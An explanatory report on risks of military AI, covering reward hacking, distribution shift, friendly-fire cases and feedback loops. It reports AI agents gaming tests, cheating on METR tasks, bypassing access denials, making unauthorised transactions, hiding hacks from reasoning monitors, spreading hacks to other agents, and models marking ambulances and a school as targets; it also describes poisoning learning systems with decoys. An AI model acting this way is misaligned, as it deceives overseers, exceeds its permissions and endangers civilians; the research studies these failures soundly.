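In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR normally estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 programming tasks and counts runs that break the rules as failures. This method gave an estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A buyer who failed to notice the cheating could have overestimated the length of task the model can handle more than twentyfold.

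GPT-6 Astra appears to behave much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used unusually difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target on computers outside the assigned task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of trials. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of trials. In another test, the models encountered a warning or were denied access while doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the obstacle in 64% of trials, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra.

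OpenAI also tested both models in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. This test is closer to ordering supplies, though its results include honest errors as well as gaming. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant trials and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. When the models had a written policy on when to ask for approval, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%.

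OpenAI was testing its own product, and it cautions that zero attacks on two planted targets is limited evidence about other tasks. It also found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. This weakens OpenAI's finding that serious misbehaviour fell by about 53% in simulated programming work, because the judge looked for misbehaviour in the written reasoning. The planted-target result is less affected because OpenAI could see what the model did.

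### How one agent's shortcut reaches the others

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied agents that work together. They first trained small models on programming problems with a flawed automatic check, and the models learned to tamper with the check instead of solving the problem. They used two of these models as "source" agents. Other agents without this training then saw programs that a source agent had written and that had passed the check, and wrote their own programs for new problems. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a hack only if they found a known trick in it and it passed the flawed check but failed a stricter one.

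Much stronger models copied the trick. With three examples from the more influential source agent, 51.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's programs were hacks, and with ten examples 84.9% were. Claude Opus 5 stayed between 15% and 18%. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%, but when its first program failed and it received the error message, it went on to produce a hack 14.5% of the time with three examples and 24.9% with ten.

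The same source agent could pass on the shortcut through a plan in ordinary language. When it wrote only the plan and could revise it after each failure, all 13 models tested produced hacks, on 2% to 41% of problems. With an ordinary planner, none did so on more than 1%.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare hack spreads. Suppose each agent sees *k* programs that passed the check, and a small fraction *x* of all such programs are hacks. The chance that one of the *k* is a hack is then about *kx*. Let θ be the chance that an agent copies the hack when it sees exactly one, and *u* its chance of passing when it sees none. About *kx*θ of the new attempts are hacks that pass, compared with about *u* that pass without one. The hacked fraction in the next round is therefore roughly *R* times *x*, where

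*R* = *k*θ/*u*.

The hack spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. As an invented example, let *k* = 5 and θ = 0.1. On hard problems, where *u* = 0.4, *R* is 1.25, so a hacked fraction of 2% grows to 2.5% and then to about 3.1%. On easier problems, where *u* = 0.8, *R* is 0.625 and the fraction shrinks to 1.25%, because enough honest solutions crowd out the hacks. In the experiments, hacks likewise tended to fade across the full set of problems but persisted in several chains of agents working on hard problems, even after the source agent had left.

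Military agents that share plans and past solutions could pass on a shortcut in the same way, most easily when honest solutions are scarce. If one supply agent learned that splitting a late delivery into two orders keeps it off the list of delays, the others would see only its excellent record. Some of the agents that assigned work in the study did favour the hacking programmer over an otherwise identical honest one. The comparison is limited, however, because all the agents in the study faced the same flawed check, and the source agents had studied documents about the testing system before their reinforcement learning. Source agents that had only the documents or only the reinforcement learning spread almost no hacking.

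### Does gaming lead to worse behaviour?

There is some evidence that models that learn to exploit badly set goals, known as reward hacking, also misbehave in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, one that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning and a baseline that did not. During training, the hacking version got worse on tests of deception about its tools and of sabotaging oversight, while the baseline improved on both. This suggests that the hacking was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general. But the study is small and uses particular software tests, and it claims only that reward hacking causes some kinds of misbehaviour.

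Hu and colleagues found that models also hid their hacks, although nobody rewarded them for doing so. The written reasoning left out or disguised about 30% of the hacks for two of the four models they trained, and nearly all of them for the other two.

### What reduces gaming, and by how much

Changing the instructions is the easiest remedy, but its results are inconsistent. The warning that Prasad and colleagues tried cut reward hacking by 6.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of that drop, with a fall of 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment made no difference. On impossible computer tasks, a warning cut Claude Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests. Claude Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the same warning, at 31.6% instead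 of 24.0%.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got better results by telling models exactly which exploit to avoid, which brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting. In real use, however, nobody would know every exploit in advance. A more practical measure was telling the agent to skip any task it could not solve. Invented answers to the empty file then fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where they fell to 7%. This worked less well for programming. For a supply agent, the form would have to accept "no data from this depot" as an entry.

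Developers can also change the training through inoculation prompting. They openly invite the exploit in the training instructions, so that the model ties the exploit to those instructions, and then remove them before use. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole almost 100% of the time with such an instruction and almost never without it. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes the protection as only partial in reinforcement learning. Anthropic used the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the highest rate in *BAITBENCH*.

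More training on the same flawed reward doesn't seem to help. In the simple simulated worlds of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models settled on a strategy that earned points before they ever tried the safe one. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) point out in *SimHack* that if a detector is added to the reward, models may learn to hide the exploit from it. They instead use smaller training runs to predict when at least half of a model's attempts will be hacks, and then choose a safer order for the training problems. The reordered training ran 96.6% longer before reaching that point. They tested this on only two small models, and it delays the problem without removing the loophole.

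Detecting cheating after the fact works better if it does not rely on the agent's own account. When Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked models about their attempted cheating, the models called it wrong less than half of the time. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, separate reviewing agents blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the program had passed the automatic check. A military reviewer, human or machine, should probably judge the work before seeing its score.

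### How far this carries over to military use

None of these experiments involved a weapon or a military unit, but several of their conditions would also arise in military work. A maintenance agent might be scored automatically on how many vehicles it lists as ready. It might work unsupervised for hours, particularly if jamming cut its link to operators. War also produces tasks with no honest solution, such as filling every fuel request when there is not enough fuel, and many of these models gamed most on impossible tasks.

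The tests differ from real military logistics in other ways. Researchers usually planted the loophole, so their rates show what agents do when a loophole exists but give little evidence of how often loopholes occur in real work. Some of the highest rates come from models running without their usual safeguards. Programming agents can often access the files that decide their score, whereas an agent that orders diesel cannot fill a tank. It may still be able to change the stock record, and the tank might not be measured until a convoy needs the fuel.

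The evidence is therefore most relevant to agents that run computer networks, report readiness or order supplies, and has little relevance to Ukraine's self-steering drones.

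## What goes wrong when a system lacks the context a person would have?

A system that lacks context can pursue the right goal and still attack the wrong target because its information is incomplete or misleading. Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to destroy enemy lorries near a bridge, and an aid agency has hired some old army lorries to carry flour across the same bridge. A soldier who had heard about the flour would hold fire, but the drone might attack.

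The system may never have received the relevant fact. The drone has a camera, but the news about the hired lorries is in an email at headquarters. More training would not help, because the two kinds of lorry look the same in the picture, so somebody has to get the information to the drone.

Alternatively, the aid agency may have painted the roofs of its lorries, so the camera records the difference, but the training footage contained no painted roofs. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those in which it is used. The network still produces an answer, but there is little reason to expect it to be right.

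A drone may learn the wrong goal. If every lorry near a bridge in the training footage was hostile, a drone that learned to "attack lorries near bridges" would have scored as well as one that learned to "attack enemy lorries". Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means learning a goal that matched the right one during training but differs from it in new conditions.

### The coin at the end of the level

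Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded a program only for getting the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles as well as before.

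A faulty reward had led the StarCraft agents to farm shields, but here the reward was sound, because the program earned it only by getting the coin. In every training level, though, the coin was at the right-hand end, so no one could tell from the training scores whether the program had learned to get the coin or to reach the end. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. That remedy depends on the developers thinking of the right thing to vary, which is harder with combat footage than with a game that has one coin.

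If the simulated interceptor described earlier had trained only against enemy drones arriving from the east, it might have learned to attack anything coming from there, including a friendly drone returning home. It would fly that attack very well. Testers using the same simulator would see perfect results. Ordinary distribution shift is often easier to notice because performance gets visibly worse, although image recognisers can also give wrong answers with high confidence. The clear examples of goal misgeneralisation so far come from games and other simulations, not from weapons.

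Distribution shift is the more immediate concern for weapons now in use. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, who argued that a battlefield will always vary more than the limited data developers use to build and check a system. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that many AI weapons rely on models and tools from civilian research, and that armed forces may deploy them without rigorous validation.

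A network's accuracy can fall when its surroundings change, even if its software doesn't. In an invented example, a network has learned to treat camouflage netting as a sign of a military vehicle. In the training footage, nets covered 90% of the military vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones. If military and civilian vehicles are equally common, about 98% of the vehicles under nets are military. The army then moves to a region where farmers hang nets over their machinery to protect it from hail, and 30% of civilian vehicles are under nets. If the other proportions stay the same, only 75% of the vehicles under nets are now military, but the network still gives them the same confidence scores.

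### How a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its pilot and navigator. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, and its computer classifies them and guides missiles towards them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the findings of the RAF's inquiry.

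The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and so would have been heading for the battery itself. It identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a friend-or-foe reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight profile met the criteria when it began to descend towards its base from about 18,000 feet. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

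Aircraft carry a friend-or-foe system to prevent this kind of mistake. A battery sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Patriot crew's equipment sent the encrypted version of the signal and got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's system had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit display might not have shown. Ground crew had checked the system before take-off and the navigator had checked the switches, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any signal during the mission.

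All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though it may have made no difference if the loss of power had stopped both kinds of reply.

The crew could not easily ask anyone else because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose friend-or-foe system had failed. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, by which it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, but people still chose to launch the missile.

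The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats, not on those in Iraq or on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to FlightGlobal, a separate US Central Command report described the operators as newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. They had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

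Brookings seems to overstate the role of automation when it suggests that automation alone was probably enough to cause the tragedy. The board listed eight contributory factors, including flight routes planned without allowing for the Patriots' positions, and found that an encrypted reply from the aircraft would have prevented both the misclassification and the launch. The Patriot worked as built, and the broken part was in the aircraft. The decisive fact, that the jet was British, was available in several places but reached neither the Patriot's computer nor its crew.

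Conditions also differed from those the Patriot force had prepared for. People had written the system's classification criteria, but the mismatch had an effect similar to that of unrepresentative training data in machine learning. The army expected heavy missile attacks, which would justify quick and highly automated firing. According to the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war. The panel described this as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1.

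### The F/A-18, and Kuwait in 2026

Another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the same war and killed its pilot. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator agreed "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, as quoted by Brookings.

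The US Army later tightened its rules. Seventeen years after the Tornado was lost, crews could engage aircraft only in manual mode, in which a person decides when to fire. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, they could use either mode and typically chose automatic. The manual-only rule protects aircraft that the computer recognises as aircraft, but it would not by itself have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the computer had classified both as missiles.

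Similar mistakes still happen. In December 2024 a US Navy ship in the Red Sea shot down a US Super Hornet after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, and both crew members ejected safely. On 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s, without killing anyone. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) treats the Kuwaiti case as a warning about AI, but the facts known when it appeared four days later did not show whether automation played a part. Both governments had acknowledged friendly fire, but neither had explained how it happened. Anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired, while the general view was that a Patriot had. If a pilot fired, the Patriot's software may have had nothing to do with it.

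### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

The 4,000-to-1 ratio matters because even a very accurate system raises mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose an image recogniser correctly identifies 99% of military vehicles and 99% of civilian ones, and scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. It flags about 10 military vehicles, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 civilian ones, which is about 100. Only about one in 11 flagged vehicles is military.

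In general, let *p* be the share of vehicles that are military, *s* the chance that the recogniser flags a military vehicle and *f* the chance that it flags a civilian one. The chance that a flagged vehicle is military is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.001, *s* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.01, this comes to 9%. If developers test the same recogniser on pictures in which half the vehicles are military, *p* is 0.5 and 99% of flags are correct. A buyer who saw only that test would expect one false alarm in every hundred flags but get about ten false alarms for every real target. With *p* at 0.001, the developers would have to cut *f* from 1% to about 0.1% to make even half of the flags correct. Distribution shift could instead raise *f*. If unfamiliar terrain increased it to 5%, the 10,000 vehicles would produce about 500 false alarms.

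A person who was right 99% of the time would also raise about 100 false alarms over 10,000 vehicles, though far more slowly. But the rarity of targets is part of the context, and a soldier who knows that the enemy left the area last week will want stronger evidence before calling something a tank. Software can make the same adjustment if somebody supplies a realistic value of *p* and keeps it up to date.

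The imbalance was even greater for the Patriot batteries, with 41,000 sorties and only nine real attacks. If the batteries had misread one sortie in a thousand as a missile (an invented rate), they would have produced 41 false alarms. They actually had fewer than 41,000 chances to make this error, because many of those aircraft never flew near a battery.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Another test that is right 99% of the time would cut the 100 false alarms to about one and keep nearly all of the 10 real finds. But a second network trained on the same footage would tend to make the same mistakes, and so would an officer looking at the same blurred picture. The friend-or-foe signal is valuable because it does not depend on how an aircraft is flying. When it failed, the Tornado's crew lost the one automatic check that could have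 corrected the computer, and the people at the console had little to go on except the computer's symbol.

Time can provide another check. Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 report on the F/A-18, argues that commanders can accept more risk to an uncrewed system than to soldiers, so it can wait or move closer to find out whether a threat is real. The Patriot crew had less freedom to wait because they believed a missile was about to hit them.

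### What commercial models marked in the Vals test

The Patriot's computer worked from radar tracks. General-purpose AI models can now examine a photograph and describe what is in it, which ought to give them more context. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (Vals AI, November 2026) describes tests of whether such models would pick out targets, and what they would pick. Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, tested 14 models from eight developers.

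For the drone test, the researchers built a 3D computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They took images from almost 200 camera positions, simulating the views of three kinds of drone, and asked the models to mark military targets. On plain requests, Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79% of responses, Claude Fable 5.2 in 73% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71%, NDTV reported. GPT-6 Astra did so in 6%, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026).

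These percentages count any marked target, including a real tank, so they measure willingness to take part, not how often the models marked civilians. Vals AI says models "often" marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers. Among the images the researchers published, NDTV found some in which Claude Opus 5.5 put boxes around ambulances and medics, and one in which it boxed 14 civilians individually. A box around an ambulance could mean that the model failed to recognise it or that it recognised the ambulance and marked it anyway, and these faults would need different fixes.

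The satellite test used real photographs from 2024 and 2025 of Minab in Iran, where a wall separates a primary school from a military compound. Each model received 32 requests to identify military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of them, or 69%, which was twice the rate of any other developer's model. OpenAI's three models never marked it on plain requests, but in ordinary conditions they mostly refused or returned an empty list, so the result does not show that they recognised a school.

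According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, a mark counted if a box covered the school building or a point fell inside its outline. By that rule, a careless box around the compound would count if it also covered the school. If a weapon used that box, it would make no difference to the children inside whether the school had been included carelessly or deliberately. The wall was visible in the pictures, so the models had some of the relevant context, but not all of it. In the real US strike on the school in February 2026, targeting staff missed an analyst's note about the site, The Decoder reported.

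In another part of the drone work, the models received the context that would stop most people. Their task was to report whether anyone was visible in an image. Each time they reported someone, they then saw a picture of the same place after a strike. Most kept reporting after seeing casualties, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stopped after several steps. More context therefore doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a system may not act on it.

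When models did refuse, their refusals were fragile. Behaviour also changed between versions. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses in the satellite test, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13%. Vals AI links Anthropic's increase to a new "constitution", the document that sets out how Claude should behave, which the company adopted in January 2026. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. Whatever the cause, a contractor who had tested one version would have learned little about how the next would behave.

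Anthropic told reporters that the results were unacceptable, that the examples "very clearly" broke its rules, and that it bans users who do this. It said it had begun building more safeguards before the report appeared, and that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses, suspends accounts that break its rules and is working on safeguards for requests about drones. Google said it forbids the use of its systems in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply, and the Pentagon declined to comment on an outside report.

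The test supports narrower conclusions than some of the coverage suggested. NDTV's headline, *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, is about accuracy, which Vals AI says it did not specifically evaluate. The test used commercial models, not the versions adapted for government customers, and most of the drone scenes were synthetic. It involved no live weapon, legal review or officer checking the output. The results are a good reason not to put these commercial models in charge of choosing targets, but they don't measure the error rate of Maven or any other military system.

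### How often people get it wrong

People also misidentify targets, even with far more context than a camera provides. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* includes two such cases. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another outside Basra, killing two soldiers and wounding two. Three days after that, an American A-10 attack aircraft hit a British combat vehicle, killing one soldier and wounding four. According to New Lines Magazine, some estimates attribute up to 20% of wartime casualties to friendly fire.

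Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has cited a finding that about half of the examined civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. If software recognised people and vehicles more reliably than soldiers do, it could save many lives.

The Afghan figure does not show that it would. It is a share of the casualties, not a rate of error per decision, so it can't be compared with the 1% in the vehicle example. If soldiers made a million correct identifications for each fatal mistake, half of the casualties could still come from misidentification. A useful comparison would test people and software on the same scenes, with the same information and time pressure, and count the mistakes of each.

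Software can also take in context that people miss. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested models on tasks such as locating a person from fragments of information. On some military and intelligence tasks, the models did work that previously only a few highly trained experts could do. A system like that might have connected a forgotten note about a school with the target list if it had access to both.

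The Belfer Center describes software designed to protect civilians. It looks for people passing through an area, or for the symbols that mark humanitarian sites, and can pause an attack when it finds them. A 1% rate of false alarms does much less harm in this role, because a false alarm only delays the attack. But crews may come to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that no civilians are there.

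## How can a system's own actions distort the data it learns from?

A system can distort its own data when its decisions determine what data it collects. Suppose an army's software sends surveillance drones wherever past sightings suggest the enemy is. The drones find more in the places they visit more often, the software counts those finds as evidence that the enemy is there, and it sends still more drones. Every sighting may be genuine, yet the record as a whole increasingly misrepresents where the enemy is. This feedback loop needs only one system and its own records, but others can arise between opposing forces or through supply orders.

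### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop in software that uses crime records to decide where to send officers. It models the software as an urn of coloured balls, in which each ball stands for a recorded crime and each colour for a district.

The same model works for drone patrols. Suppose a patrol finds an enemy position 10% of the time over district A and 12% of the time over district B. The urn starts with ten balls for each district. The software draws a ball at random, sends a patrol to that ball's district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds something, the software adds another ball for that district. Whether or not the patrol finds anything, nobody learns anything about the other district.

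The first 100 patrols split about evenly, with five finds in A and six in B. The urn now holds 15 balls for A and 16 for B, so B gets slightly more of the next patrols. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should match each district's share of the crime, which would give B 12/22 of them, or 54.5%. Ignoring random variation, B reaches that share after about 310 patrols, but its share keeps rising, to 60% after about 1,500 patrols and 75% after about 85,000.

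To see why, let *x* be B's share of the balls. The chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

0.12*x* / (0.12*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)),

which is larger than *x* unless *x* is 0 or 1. Even at the correct share of 54.5%, B produces 59% of the new finds. Its advantage counts twice, because B gets more patrols and each patrol there finds more. Ensign and colleagues proved that the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference. Their own example used rates of 10% and 11%.

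If the rates are equal, chance decides how patrols are split between the districts. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to settle on any split, so there is a one in five chance that one of two identical districts ends up with at least 90% of the patrols.

The drift is slow in this example because the urn keeps every find for ever. Software that uses only recent finds drifts much faster. Suppose an army flies 1,000 patrols a week and divides them in proportion to the previous week's finds:

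| Week | Patrols over A | Patrols over B | Finds in A | Finds in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 455 | 545 | 45 | 65 |
| 3 | 410 | 590 | 41 | 71 |
| 6 | 287 | 713 | 29 | 86 |
| 11 | 139 | 861 | 14 | 103 |
| 21 | 25 | 975 | 3 | 117 |

This might not matter to an army that only wants as many finds as possible. Sending every patrol to B is then the right answer, because each one has a better chance there. But a commander who reads the record as a map will wrongly conclude that A is nearly empty. The software also adjusts slowly if the enemy moves. If the two rates swapped in week 21, the patrols would take another 20 weeks to return to an even split.

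### Correcting for where the patrols looked

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. They paired the district with the most recorded crime with the one that ranked second. The top district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them. They then simulated PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities used. Its allocations swung widely from run to run and did not settle at the right share. These simulations show how the method behaves on estimated crime rates, but they don't establish what happened in Oakland.

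Their correction discards a larger share of finds from places that get more patrols. If B gets 90% of the patrols, the software discards 90% of the finds from B and 10% of the finds from A. Out of 1,000 patrols, 900 go to B and make 108 finds, while 100 go to A and make 10. The software keeps about 10.8 finds from B and 9 from A, a ratio of 12 to 10, which pulls B's share of patrols back towards 54.5%. Dividing finds by patrols gives the same ratio, since 108/900 is 12% and 10/100 is 10%. In the simulations, the correction brought both the urn and PredPol close to the right shares on average, though PredPol's results remained noisy.

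Ten finds is a small sample, however, and a district with no patrols has no finds to correct. An army would therefore have to keep sending some patrols to places where it expects to find little.

Information from other sources also weakens the feedback loop. Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, and satellites or informants might provide similar information in war. If such reports reflect the true rates and count as much as the patrols' own finds, B receives 56.8% of the patrols under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derived, which is close to the correct share. So the loop runs away completely only if the system relies almost entirely on its own finds. But real reports are patchier than the formula assumes, and PredPol still drifted in the simulations that included reports.

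### When a strike destroys the evidence

No publicly documented case shows such a loop in a targeting system, so extending the idea to targeting is an inference. The problem could be worse in targeting than in policing, because a strike can destroy the evidence that would show the target was wrong.

In the region described earlier, farmers hang nets over their machinery, and only 75% of the vehicles under nets are military. Suppose drones strike 100 of these vehicles, including 25 civilian ones, and the video afterwards shows burnt metal. Analysts recognise five of the civilian vehicles and record the other 95 strikes as successes. In the record, 95% of the netted vehicles are now military. If developers retrain the network on that record, it will flag netted vehicles with more confidence, and the next 100 strikes will add to the error. These false entries resemble the body counts in Vietnam,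 but they would also change what the weapon attacks next.

The correction for uneven patrols can't fix this, because it assumes that every find is real. Dividing 95 recorded successes by 100 strikes still gives 95%. Entering unverified strikes as unknown would help. Even then, analysts might find a wrecked tank easier to confirm than a wrecked tractor, so the verified strikes could still make the weapon look too accurate. Checking a random sample of strikes by other means, such as sending troops to inspect the wrecks, would give a fairer estimate.

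*Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI models for drones on 500,000 hours of video from the war. The worst error would be to count an unverified strike as proof of a correct target, but people can avoid this by labelling vehicles from the footage before the explosion. Even so, drone crews presumably filmed mostly where they expected to find something, so quiet areas may be missing from the footage.

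### Why testing says less about a weapon that keeps learning

These loops can form whenever past finds guide the next search or are used to train the next version, even if the weapon doesn't learn in flight. A weapon that learned during use could complete the whole loop by itself, perhaps before anyone had looked at the data.

Suppose testers put a static weapon (one that has stopped learning) through 3,000 realistic trials and it never attacks a civilian vehicle. If it made that mistake more than once in 1,000 trials on average, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no mistakes. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is lower, provided that the battlefield resembles the trials and the weapon doesn't change. A continually learning weapon changes with its first update, after which the 3,000 trials apply only to an earlier version. To be confident about later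 versions, testers would have to predict what the weapon will encounter and how each encounter will change it.

A gun that learns to aim farther ahead of a fast vehicle is still shooting at the same vehicle. It is more worrying if the gun changes how it identifies military vehicles, because it may then start shooting at different ones. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls for a new legal review whenever learning affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, which could cover both kinds of learning. It also warns that a machine-learning weapon's behaviour could change after an attack has begun, in ways its user did not foresee.

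### How an enemy can supply the wrong lessons

An enemy can exploit a system's learning without hacking anything. Homeland Security News Wire notes that camouflage, deception and electronic warfare can distort what a system observes and so create weaknesses in how it adapts. Decoys also fool static systems, but those return to normal once the decoys are gone, while a learning system may carry the false lesson into later attacks.

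The two districts show how little deception this might take. Suppose the enemy is equally active in both, so patrols find something 10% of the time in each. The enemy then plants enough decoys in B to raise the rate there to 12%. The numbers in the table apply again, and by week 11 B has 86% of the patrols while the enemy moves more freely in A. The correction by Ensign and colleagues would hold B's share at about 54.5%, which removes most of the benefit to the enemy, but it would not expose the decoys.

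An enemy could also train a system to ignore real targets. Say a network has learned from 50 lorries with a white stripe on the roof, 40 of them military. The enemy then drives 150 empty striped lorries around on harmless errands, and analysts label them civilian. Now only 40 of the 200 striped lorries in the data, or 20%, are military. If the weapon attacks only lorries it rates as more than 50% likely to be military, the enemy can protect its ammunition lorries by painting white stripes on them.

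The opposite lesson is more dangerous for civilians. If soldiers move weapons in bakery vans for a week, a system that learns from those finds may keep attacking bakery vans after the soldiers have switched to something else.

### Does any weapon in service learn in use?

No weapon publicly known to be in service seems to learn in use, though secret programmes could be further along. AI in current drones compares camera images with examples uploaded beforehand, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. Andreas Hellander, who runs Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes software for military AI, said in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* (2026) that small drones typically run an approved model in flight, and that retraining takes place on the ground or on a more capable computer near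 the front. Learning on board "exists in research", he said, but uncontrolled retraining during a mission would make it very hard to be sure that the system is safe to use.

Teledyne, a contractor in a US research programme called Lifelong Learning Machines, reported that it had demonstrated an agent that supervised its own learning and tracked its own uncertainty, so that it adapted only when conditions were suitable.

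The term "active learning" can make ordinary systems sound more adaptive than they are. In a surveillance test for the Swedish Air Force, a computer in an Uppsala laboratory kept up "active learning" after the testers cut its connection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* uses "active" for systems that keep learning during use. But Hellander uses "active learning" for software that picks out images worth adding to the training data, such as those of unfamiliar objects, which a person then labels. Developers retrain the model on those images and test it against a benchmark. Before an operator approves it, they can also run it in shadow mode, where it processes the same data as the current model but has no control.

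### Why armies update their systems anyway

A frozen system falls behind an enemy that changes. Suppose a recogniser spots 95% of enemy vehicles, and each month the enemy disguises a tenth of its remaining undisguised vehicles so that the recogniser always misses them. After six months it would spot only about half of the enemy's vehicles. Civilians can suffer too, because a frozen drone would never learn that an aid agency had painted the roofs of its lorries.

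Hellander told TecnoAndroid (*Scaleout Systems*) that a model trained in a desert would work badly in a city, and that lasting advantage comes from releasing several new versions within a single day or operation. His company sells the means to do this, but others without that interest also see the need. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the Center for Naval Analyses, said in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that a drone relying only on the data it carries will struggle when conditions change quickly. Ukraine's defence AI chief expects the side whose system has more data and interprets it better to gain the advantage (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*).

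The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* argues that military systems must support regular retraining on recent mission data. It also warns that this data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately adversarial, so an army has most reason to distrust the data it most needs for updates. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* notes that repeatedly tuning a weapon to one setting can make it perform worse in others, including some that its original training covered.

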